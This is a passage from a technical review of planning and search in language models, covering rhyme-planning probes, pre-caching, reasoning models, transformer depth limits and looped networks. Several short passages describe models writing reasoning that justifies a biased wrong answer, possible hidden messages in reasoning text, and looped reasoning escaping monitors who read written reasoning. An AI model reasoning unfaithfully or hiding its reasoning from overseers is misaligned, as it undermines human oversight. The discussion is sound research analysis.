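*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar split. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, linear probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme word controls the ending. Around layer 30, five attention heads copy the information to the line break, which controls the ending from then on. The other models also have the information at the line break but use the rhyme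 word instead, so a successful probe again did not show that the model used what the probe found.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a word's feature at the line break made the model write that word immediately in 703 of 720 samples, and did not change the rhyme. He considers this a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not a refutation, partly because his method of finding features favors those that promote the next word.

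Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, edited rhyme features in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights.

| Study | Model | Edit | Lines with the new ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Add a word at the line break | 70% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Replace activations at the line break | 63% at the best layer |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Same | Near 0% |
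| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 8 and 14 billion weights | Swap rhyme features at the end of the first line | About 40% |
| Jacopin | Small open models | Replace activations at the line break, all layers | 11 of 1,260, against 4 without the edit |

The size of a model does not explain these differences, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both changes the rhyme and causes the model to write a context that suits that word. They found little planning of this kind in Qwen-3. When steered toward a new rhyme, the model was just as likely to reach it after the words of its original line as after the words it had written while steered. Instead, features that detect the approaching end of the line make the model retrieve the rhyme from the first line.

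This result and that of the deletion test in *What's the plan?* are both compatible with models that mostly improvise and lean a little toward the rhyme as they write. The results seem to contradict each other because the tests left the model with different information. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and continued steering, so the model could find the rhyme whatever the middle of the line contained. The deletion test removed the first line and left the model only the middle, so it can detect slight preparation for the rhyme that Hanna and Ameisen's test would miss.

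### Planning one word ahead, and in code

Planning over shorter distances is easier to find. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a" on such prompts, while the one with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected the mid-sized models' mistakes. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) also reports that a probe applied just before the article ranks the correct next word after it among its five best guesses about 90% of the time.

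Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to Gemma-2-2B. When given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed the test. On 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, they found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest.

In one task, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. A feature for the "2" was already active when the model wrote the first bracket. Suppressing it made the model abandon the formula for a recursive program that failed. An earlier version of the model, without instruction tuning, had this feature too, but it also had a feature for a competing plan, a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature restored the correct formula.

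How far ahead a model represents its output depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a short horizon for strings generated by a grammar and a longer one for finding paths. The models also retained information about unused correct continuations, which could be a sign of search. However, *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a model may encode alternatives because it has learned the environment's structure. For example, a maze network that represents which corridors connect has information about every route, whether or not it has evaluated any of them. The probe used to detect the alternatives might also be constructing them itself.

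### Preparing for later tokens

A language model's activations can predict later tokens even if the model computed those activations only to predict the next token. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations for why activations predict later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is useless for the next token because it will help with later ones. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones.

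The training signal shows where pre-caching could come from. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the weights used at position $i$. All copies are equal, and the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j\ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j>i$ train the computation at one position to improve later predictions. *Myopic* training leaves them out. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never optimized those activations for later use.

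Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires preparation. Each position receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, and the model must output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1\\ x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0.\end{cases}$$

The easy way to solve the task is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add up the last ten when the switch is on. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to do this, with a loss of 0.003 when the switch was on 30% of the time. The myopic version had to compute ten sines at once, and its loss was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

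The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier positions. The model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier activations without being trained to prepare them for later use. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

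Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 and 3.29. Myopic models learned grammar about as well as normal ones, so something other than grammar must cause the gap. Rofin et al. also identified a third source of apparently useless features. Every position uses the same weights, so a feature useful at one position will also appear where it is not needed.

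For Gemma 2 2B, they removed features one at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

where $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$ after an edit at position $i$. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, features with a high $Q$ should be the most useful for predicting future tokens. They were less useful than the others. Rofin and colleagues concluded that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning.

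This is good evidence about where most look-ahead comes from, but breadcrumbs and planning are not mutually exclusive. The "accountant" feature helps predict the next token, because it determines the article, so training can produce it without pre-caching. It still represents a future word and affects the current one. A rhyme stored at the line break helps little with the first word of the new line, so it probably depends on pre-caching. This may partly explain why planning for an article is easier to find than planning for a rhyme.

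### How reasoning models learn to try and check

A model can look further ahead in a single forward pass than it readily learns to in training. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models on planning problems that all needed the same number of hidden steps, and rewarded only fully correct solutions. The models found deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but fell short of the 15 or more steps that small transformers had reached when their training also included easier problems. When every problem needs the same number of steps, training doesn't reward a partly learned procedure, as it would with easier problems included.

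Written text removes the limit on dependent steps. A *reasoning model* writes out its work, sometimes at great length, before it answers. Developers typically train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a simple version, the model writes several solutions $y$ to a problem $x$, and each one changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

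where $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the average reward. Every token in a successful solution becomes more likely, including any false starts. Nobody has to specify when the model should check its work. If it sometimes writes "that can't be right, try another way", and such solutions succeed more often than average, training makes the habit more common.

To find two whole numbers that add up to 13 and multiply to 36, a model might try 6 and 7, get 42, try 5 and 8, get 40, and then try 4 and 9. This is a search as defined earlier, written out in text that anyone can read.

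### Systematic search and wandering

Search written out as text is often unsystematic. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examines whether reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 search in their text. One of the models it covers seemed to attempt a full solution, sometimes give it up early, and then start on a different approach. A tree search would instead have gone back to a particular step and branched there.

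Developers can also teach search by imitation. For a maze, they could record everything the exploring program does, including the dead ends, and train a model to continue such records. This model would learn the program's procedure, whereas the imitator described at the start learned only its first turns. The same work includes synthetic search records for mathematics, made with Gemini 1.5 using Monte Carlo tree search and A\*. A search over text can repeat itself because two branches may express the same idea in different words. In a maze, by contrast, a program can easily recognize a junction it has visited.

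In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) examined several leading models of the time and found invalid steps, repeated exploration and conclusions that did not follow from the preceding reasoning. They called the models wanderers, which appear competent on simple tasks but perform much worse as problems become more complex.

Suppose one of eight routes leads out of a maze. A systematic explorer finds it within eight attempts, but a wandering explorer, which picks a route at random each time and keeps no record, has a $(7/8)^8$, or 34%, chance of still not having found it. After eight failures, the systematic explorer can also conclude that there is no exit, which the wandering explorer can never do. A reasoning model has a record of its earlier attempts in the text, but it has to use that record. Lu and colleagues' results describe models from early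 2025 and do not set a limit for later ones. Unsystematic exploration can also be part of a search, as in Monte Carlo tree search, which begins with random play.

### Amortized steps in a written search

A reasoning model generates each token with a forward pass through fixed weights. It decides whether to check a result, go back or give up in the same way, since it has no hand-written program like AlphaZero's to control what it explores and when it stops. Each token and each decision is amortized, and the search exists only in the sequence, where the results of one attempt influence the next.

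Evaluation can be amortized or direct. When the model multiplies 5 by 8 and compares the result with 36, it tests the candidate against the objective, which makes the system semi-amortized in Amos's sense. When it writes "this looks promising", it relies on a learned estimate, like AlphaZero's value $v$. Millidge described step-by-step prompting as eliciting a very basic form of direct optimization, which training has since developed much further.

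A model that makes better first guesses needs less search. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) randomly sampled alternative lines of reasoning for five models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On all four benchmarks, some alternatives were both shorter and more accurate than the model's usual output, but they were rare, especially for larger models. The paper attributes this difference to stronger internal planning in larger models. The difference could also arise if larger models had stored better first guesses, as AlphaZero's policy does after learning from its own searches.

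### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A search written out as text shows how a model reached its answer only if the model used it. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between Haiku's explanation and its internal computation when they asked it to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But it gave this explanation after the answer, and text written before an answer could still influence it.

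*What's the plan?* cites more direct evidence from experiments in 2023 and 2025. When researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, the models, including newer reasoning models, often wrote reasoning that justified it. In these cases, the suggested answer must have shaped the reasoning before the model stated it, much as a planned rhyme shapes the line of verse leading to it.

Other results suggest that models do not usually have the whole solution in advance. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes on a model's activations predicted the next two steps of its reasoning text, with the right token among their top five predictions more than half the time. Accuracy was lower for later steps, except on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could have computed an answer without yet having computed the words that lead to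 it.

How much the text matters probably depends on the problem. If a model can find the answer in one pass, it can write almost anything beforehand and still be right. If the problem needs more dependent steps than the model has layers, some of the computation has to pass through the text. Even then, the text may encode something other than what a reader would understand from it, which was Millidge's worry about hidden messages. Tokens can also help without carrying any message. In a multiplication task, Wu and colleagues found signs that models use the positions of meaningless filler tokens for computation that later positions read through attention.

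Researchers can test whether a model uses a written plan by editing the plan, much as they do with plans in the activations. Suppose a model is asked for two numbers that add to 13 and multiply to 36, and it writes "5 times 8 is 40" while working. If someone changes the 40 to 36 and the model then answers 5 and 8, it was using that line. If it still answers 4 and 9, it may have ignored the line or noticed the mistake.

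## Fixed-depth and looped networks

A model that searches by writing out its steps can continue as long as it produces tokens, but a search inside a forward pass must finish within the network's layers. Each layer is one serial step, because it can use only what earlier layers have computed. Width, the number of activations in a layer, limits how many branches the network can work on during that step.

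Suppose a network needs two layers to look one junction further into a maze, and each junction has three onward paths. With 20 layers, it can look ten junctions ahead, which gives $3^{10}=59{,}049$ partial routes. If it stored each route separately, every further junction would triple the number of activations. But many routes pass through the same squares, so the network can instead mark the squares it has reached, and a maze of 1,000 squares needs only 1,000 marks. The same method saves much less storage in chess, where different lines of play usually lead to different positions.

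Extra width cannot replace missing layers when each step of a search depends on the one before. Monte Carlo tree search chooses each new branch using the results so far, so the fourteen iterations in the maze with three corridors had to happen in order. A 20-layer network could examine many branches at once, but it could use the results to redirect its search only a few times. Leela evaluates several lines in parallel, with no sign that early results redirect the search, which is consistent with this limit.

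### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theorists express the limit in terms of circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers, however long the input is. The circuits may grow wider, but only polynomially (with the square of the input's length, for example), and their gates can check whether most of their inputs are on. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites proofs that such circuits can simulate transformers with softmax attention and limited numerical precision. No choice of weights therefore lets such a transformer solve a problem outside TC⁰ for inputs of every length.

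Deciding whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit is probably a problem of this kind. It amounts to deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, which a program can do with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The problems that programs can solve with so little memory form the class L, and connectivity is as hard as any of them. As *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains, the limit on transformers therefore depends on the conjecture that L is not contained in TC⁰.

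Several well-known hardness conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026, so it is worth checking this one. OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, and held that every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as

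$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The limit on transformers does not depend on ETH. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not provide constant-depth circuits for connectivity, so the conjecture about L and TC⁰, which is still unproved, would remain as plausible as before. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that theorists are far from proving such lower bounds in general and cannot yet show that any problem in NP, the class that includes 3-SAT, needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with input length.

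Many results that assumed ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) derive these weaker versions from a 1990 hypothesis that satisfiability on inputs of length $L$ cannot be solved in time $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$ for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithm is consistent with this hypothesis. Hard search problems therefore still seem to need nearly exponential time in the worst case, whether a program or a network does the search.

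### How far a few layers can reach

The limit on fixed depth applies to inputs of unlimited length, but real inputs have bounded length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can solve graph connectivity if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

Logarithmic depth is enough because a network can combine partial results in pairs. Suppose a network has to work out the order of five cups after 64 rearrangements. Following the moves one at a time takes 64 steps. If the network merges neighboring moves in pairs, leaving 32 combined moves, then 16 and so on, it needs only six rounds. Similarly, in a graph, it can first find every pair of points joined by a route of up to two edges, then up to four, then up to eight.

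In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 32 layers are enough for graphs with up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for graphs with up to 2.1 billion, which works out to two more layers each time the graph doubles in size. Without extra depth, the network's width would have to grow faster than any polynomial. A fixed-depth model that wrote out intermediate steps would need the number of steps to grow faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

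These results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on tasks like the one with the cups, the depth at which training succeeded closely matched their theory. Training on graphs has worked less well.

### Finding paths in trees and graphs

Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a small transformer to output the path from a tree's root to a goal, given the root, the goal and a list of the tree's edges. They found that the model starts at the goal and climbs toward the root, one edge per layer. It also climbs from other points in the tree at the same time, stores the resulting pieces of path at selected token positions and joins them later. This helps when the path has more edges than the network has layers.

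Each node below the root of a tree has only one parent, so a network that works backward up the tree never has to choose between routes. It works through the given problem in several steps, but it doesn't search in the sense of comparing candidates. In a general graph, several edges can lead into the same node, so working backward can require a choice.

Saparov and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on general graphs, where each point can have several edges in and out. When the training graphs were suitably chosen, the networks learned to find paths. For every point $v$ at once, they compute a set $R(v)$ of points that can be reached from it, and each layer enlarges the sets by merging them:

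$$R_{k+1}(v)=\bigcup_{u\in R_k(v)} R_k(u).$$

If $R_k(v)$ contains everything within four steps of $v$, then $R_{k+1}(v)$ contains everything within eight. The right next step is a neighbor whose set contains the goal. A network that does this checks several options against a goal, so it is closer to a search than the tree network is. Its reach also grows much faster with each layer.

But the networks had more trouble learning the task as the graphs got larger. Neither adding parameters nor letting the model write out its exploration solved this. Saparov and colleagues concluded that increasing model size alone would not produce robust search, which is a lot to infer from small transformers trained on one artificial task. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites a study in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and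 argues that a transformer needs the right training data to learn a correct algorithm. The experiments by Saparov and colleagues do show that a network can have enough layers for an algorithm and still fail to learn it.

### Running the same layers again

A looped network gets more serial steps by reusing its layers. In the notation of Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, slightly simplified, it works in four stages:

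1. Encode the input $x$ once: $e=P(x)$.
2. Choose a starting state $h_0$, such as $e$ itself or random numbers.
3. Apply the same layers $K$ times: $h_{k+1}=F(h_k,e)$.
4. Decode the last state into an output: $y=C(h_K)$.

$P$ is called the *prelude*, $F$ the *recurrent core* and $C$ the *coda*. Each is a stack of ordinary transformer layers, and a language model runs all four stages for every token. The Sokoban network is also looped, but it carries its state over from one move to the next.

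Supplying $e$ again in every round is called *input injection*. For example, suppose the state is a single number and the update is $F(h,e)=\tfrac12h+e$, with $e=1$. Starting from 0, the state goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on toward 2. Starting from 8, it goes to 5, 3.5, 2.75 and also on toward 2. For any input the state approaches $2e$, so the result depends on the input and not on the starting point. Without injection the update is $\tfrac12h$, and the state shrinks to 0 whatever the input. A real network can avoid this by preserving the input inside $h$, but that leaves less room in $h$ for other information.

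The usual reference points are two models from 2025, Huginn and Ouro. Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It has a separate prelude and coda, starts from a random state and injects the encoded input in every round. Ouro, by Zhu and colleagues, has no prelude or coda layers. It starts from the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, and runs its whole stack repeatedly without injecting them again. It was trained on trillions of tokens and often matches much larger ordinary models.

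Huang and colleagues compared the Ouro and Huginn designs by training small models that each stored 28 layers and executed 112. The Ouro design ran all 28 layers four times. The Huginn design ran eight layers once, twelve layers eight times, and another eight layers once. With the same data and nearly the same computation, the complete Huginn design did better on all ten benchmarks.

Looping only the middle layers raised the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 20.8% to 32.8%. Adding input injection then improved results on tasks that depend on details in the prompt, such as writing a program to a specification, but lowered the MATH500 score to 29.2%. Random starting states did not consistently help.

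The same experiments included ordinary networks with 28 and 112 different layers. The looped model below is the one without input injection.

| Benchmark | 28 layers, run once | 28 layers, looped to 112 | 112 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.2% | 28.6% | 38.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.9% | 47.3% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 12.8% | 32.8% | 47.6% |

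Looping closed 94% of the gap between the two ordinary networks on school mathematics but only 25% on factual recall. This would be expected if facts are stored in the weights while multi-step problems mostly need serial computation. Any procedure with several dependent steps would benefit from looping, so the result does not show that the extra steps are a search.

### What one loop is worth

A layer that runs four times requires about as much computation as four different layers, and contributes less. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference by training 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops and the same number of executed layers. They fitted the loss $L$ with

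$$L = E + \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad M = N_1 + r^{\varphi}N_2,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $M$ the effective number of parameters. $N_1$ counts the parameters outside the loop, $N_2$ those inside it, and $r$ the loops. The other letters are fitted constants. If $\varphi=1$, looping a layer would be as good as adding new ones, and if $\varphi=0$, it would add nothing.

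The result was $\varphi=0.46$. With four loops, the core therefore performs like one with $4^{0.46}\approx1.9$ times as many parameters. For example, a model with 410 million parameters, roughly half of them in the loop, performs like an ordinary model with $200+1.9\times200\approx580$ million, but training it takes as much computation as training an ordinary model with $200+4\times200=1{,}000$ million.

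The exponent that Schwethelm and colleagues report is an average over ordinary text. They found no reliable differences on mathematical problems at their small scale, so the exponent does not conflict with the gains that Huang and colleagues measured. Huang's group also trained a larger looped model that uses only some of its 8 billion stored parameters for each token. With equal computation, it beat an ordinary model with four times as many stored parameters on GSM8K and matched it on MATH500. Looped models seem a reasonable choice for reasoning tasks when memory is scarce, but a poor one for storing knowledge.

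The exponent $\varphi$ also depends on the training method. Full training sends gradients back through every round, so it must store every round's activations. *Truncated* training computes gradients only for the last few rounds. In these experiments it used about 30% less training computation per token, and the models reached a lower loss because the savings allowed training on more text. But $\varphi$ fell to 0.38, meaning each loop was less useful, probably because early rounds learn less when no gradient reaches them directly. Replacing the simple input injection with *hyperconnections*, which carry two parallel streams of activations between rounds, raised $\varphi$ to 0.65.

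### When more loops make answers worse

A looped network can run for more loops than it did in training, which could give it extra time on a hard problem, but accuracy often peaks and then falls as loops are added. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, report that the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model's accuracy on GSM8K had fallen 20.47% from its peak after eight loops. They suspect that models overfit to the number of loops used in training.

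In one experiment, researchers trained a single looped layer to add four-digit numbers in four rounds, then ran it for more rounds. The outcome depended on where the layer normalized its activations (rescaled them to a standard size). When it normalized only the input to each update, the state kept growing, and accuracy held for a while before collapsing. When it normalized the state after each update, the state stayed bounded but settled on bad answers.

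One remedy is to vary the number of loops randomly during training, as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn, so that the network cannot rely on stopping at a particular loop. In the addition experiments, this kept accuracy high far beyond the usual point for the first kind of layer, but it did not fully remove the problem.

Yang and colleagues added a penalty that makes the loop's state converge. In the one-number example, the state converges because each update halves any deviation from 2. If the update multiplied deviations by 1.1 instead, they would grow. For a network, the corresponding factor is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix $\partial F/\partial h$, which the penalty reduces. Combined with random loop counts, the penalty made extra rounds harmless on addition problems. On GSM8K, it raised Ouro's peak accuracy by 4.01% and reduced the drop after the peak to 8.26%. The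 model tolerates extra rounds better, but they still do not improve its answers on real problems.

Extra loops can hurt performance even when the model trained with them. For *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained separate 7-billion-parameter coding models with different numbers of loops, each on 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the model without looping scored 43.0%, the one with two loops scored 64.4%, and the one with three scored 27.6%.

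These models have an unusual design that runs several rounds in parallel. To allow this, each token receives the preceding token's state from the previous round instead of its own. This mismatch does about the same damage in every round, while each additional round helps less. The drop at three loops may therefore come from this shortcut, and Huang and colleagues' models did well with eight ordinary loops. The gain at two loops is more impressive, but the looped model also did about twice the computation per token.

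### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to run a fixed number of loops. Other rules stop sooner on easy tokens. In Ouro, a small trained component determines after each loop whether to stop. Huginn can stop once its state or its predictions hardly change from one loop to the next. Neither of these rules checks whether the answer is right, so the second also stops a model whose state has settled on a wrong answer.

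Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, give the largest possible speedup from stopping early as

$$S=\frac{F_0+r_{\max}F_r}{F_0+\bar d\,F_r},$$

where $F_r$ is the computation in one loop, $F_0$ the computation outside the loop, $r_{\max}$ the maximum number of loops and $\bar d$ the average. If tokens use 2.5 of 4 loops on average and almost everything happens inside the loop, the model can run 1.6 times as fast. If the prelude and coda together take as much computation as two loops, the figure is only 1.33.

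Servers normally process many users' tokens in batches, which break up when tokens stop at different times. The researchers' scheduler regroups tokens between rounds. It achieved up to 99% of the possible speedup on Ouro and 83% to 96% on Huginn, whose separate prelude and coda make regrouping harder.

### Loops compared with written reasoning

Both loops and written reasoning give a model more serial steps with the same weights. In Huang and colleagues' Huginn design, each extra loop runs 12 layers and each extra written token runs 112, so a loop takes about a ninth as much computation as a token. But extra loops usually apply to every token. Going from 8 to 16 loops over a 200-token answer adds 19,200 layer runs, as many as writing 171 more tokens. Loops are therefore efficient when most tokens need a little more computation. When one hard step needs much more, they waste computation unless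 the model can stop looping early on the other tokens.

Memory use depends on the *cache*, where a transformer keeps the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. A standard fully looped model stores a separate set for each loop, so running four loops over 1,000 tokens takes as much cache space as running one loop and writing 3,000 more tokens. Some looped models overwrite a single set instead, so the cache doesn't grow with the number of loops, but they may need special training. Written reasoning always lengthens the text, but it needs no change to the network.

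A loop can also pass on more information than a written token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, whereas a loop passes thousands of numbers to the next round. In a search, those numbers could represent many half-evaluated routes at once, which a model writing text would have to list one by one.

A search inside a loop is harder to read than one written out as text, although the text is not always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The loop produces only activations, and finding a plan in them takes the kind of probing and editing that researchers needed for the Sokoban network. If developers moved more reasoning from text into loops, people who monitor models by reading their reasoning would see less of it.

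Huginn, Ouro and LoopCoder-v2 are openly described looped research models. No developer of a leading deployed model has publicly documented using a looped architecture. These developers disclose little about their designs, so their silence is only weak evidence that they don't use loops.

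## What looped networks compute as they iterate

A network that runs the same layers repeatedly can use the extra rounds in several ways. It might run one algorithm for more steps, improve a complete but flawed answer, or settle toward a *fixed point*, a state that another round leaves unchanged. Or it might keep several candidate answers and compare them, which is the only one of these uses that is a search. The states between the first round and the last should look different in each case.

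| What the loop does | Intermediate states | Effect of extra rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one algorithm | Correct partial results | Larger problems become solvable |
| Refines one answer | Complete answers with fewer and fewer errors | Gains that shrink over time |
| Settles to a fixed point | Smaller and smaller changes | None, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Compares alternatives | Several candidates, and a score that predicts which survives | A better candidate can replace the leading one |

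A network can do more than one of these at once. For example, an algorithm that has finished is also at a fixed point, so convergence alone is weak evidence about how a network found its answer.

### Mazes larger than those in training

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced a task in which a recurrent network receives a picture of a maze and has to mark every pixel on the best route. Schwarzschild, Bansal and their co-authors then reported in 2021 and 2022 that networks trained on small mazes could solve larger ones by running for more rounds.

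Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues retested DT-Net, the best of Bansal's networks, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024). DT-Net had trained only on 9 by 9 mazes, but after 3,000 rounds it solved all 100 of their 99 by 99 mazes.

A simple rule can do this if a program repeats it enough times. In *dead-end filling*, each round fills in every open square that has only one open neighbor, except the start and the exit. In the maze below, S is the start, E is the exit and # is a wall.

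```
S 1 2 3 E
# a # d #
# b c # #
```

The first round fills c and d. That turns b into a dead end, so the second round fills b, and the third fills a. The fourth round changes nothing, and the squares still open are the route from S to E. The number of rounds depends on the longest dead end, so a larger maze needs more rounds but uses the same rule. The algorithm stores one mark per square and doesn't list or compare routes.

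DT-Net gave the same output as dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many where dead-end filling is wrong. For example, removing the wall between c and d creates a loop. Every square on the loop has at least two open neighbors, so the rule fills nothing and leaves both routes marked. DT-Net makes the same mistake on mazes with loops, and running it for more than 30 rounds does not help.

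DT-Net's behavior doesn't perfectly match dead-end filling, though. In the training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbor. Dead-end filling still works if the start moves to square 1, which has three open neighbors. But when Knutson and colleagues allowed such starts, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. When they retrained the network with a few looped mazes, it solved many more mazes with loops but got worse at larger mazes, and they could no longer match its behavior to any algorithm they knew.

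Bansal's group had suggested that these networks succeed because they converge to a fixed point. But on the 59 by 59 mazes, DT-Net's state ended up alternating between two points in 98 of 100 cases, with no loss of accuracy. A second network, PI-Net, always reached a fixed point but failed on some of the larger mazes.

### Two small networks for hard puzzles

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a looped network of that name (HRM), with 27 million parameters, that learns hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples. It has a low-level state $z_L$, which it updates several times for each update of a high-level state $z_H$:

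$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\, z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\, z_L).$$

Here $x$ is the encoded puzzle, and an output layer computes the answer from $z_H$. HRM repeats this process for up to 16 *segments*, and training compares the answer with the correct one after each segment.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network for both updates. She interprets $z_H$ as the current answer and $z_L$ as working memory, and found that performance dropped with more than two states or with only one.

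The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. Maze-Hard uses 30 by 30 mazes. ARC-AGI problems require working out a rule from a few pairs of example grids and applying it to a new one. The second version of TRM replaces attention with a layer that has separate weights for each position in the grid.

| | Same-sized network without loops | HRM | TRM with attention | TRM without attention |
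|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0.0 | 55.0 | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| Maze-Hard | 0.0 | 74.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

Some of these scores depend heavily on the test set. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% and 2% on hidden ARC tasks. In *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026), HRM solved 0.3% of mazes that had only one correct solution, and TRM solved 44.9%.

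### Where the gains come from

The two-level hierarchy that gave HRM its name contributes little. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the outer loop over segments, the score on ARC-AGI-1 came within about five percentage points of HRM's. The outer loop contributes much more. A second segment raised the score by 13 points, and eight segments doubled it.

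Most of that benefit came from looping during training. A model trained with 16 segments but run for only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. If the loop were mainly a search, stopping it after the first segment should have removed most of the gain.

HRM also does not work out ARC rules when it runs. It receives the new grid and an identifier for the task, but not the task's example grids, which it has already seen in training. When trained only on examples from the test tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. ARC Prize concluded that gradient descent stores a program for each task in the weights and that the loop applies it.

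Sudoku is a better test of what looping adds because every puzzle has the same rules. Huang, Geng and Kolter started with an ordinary network and made one addition at a time.

| Network | Training puzzles solved | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 42 different blocks, run once | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 blocks, run 21 times | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| 16 times as many rounds, with weight updates along the way | 94.9% | 74.7% |
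| Two states updated at different rates | 99.3% | 76.5% |
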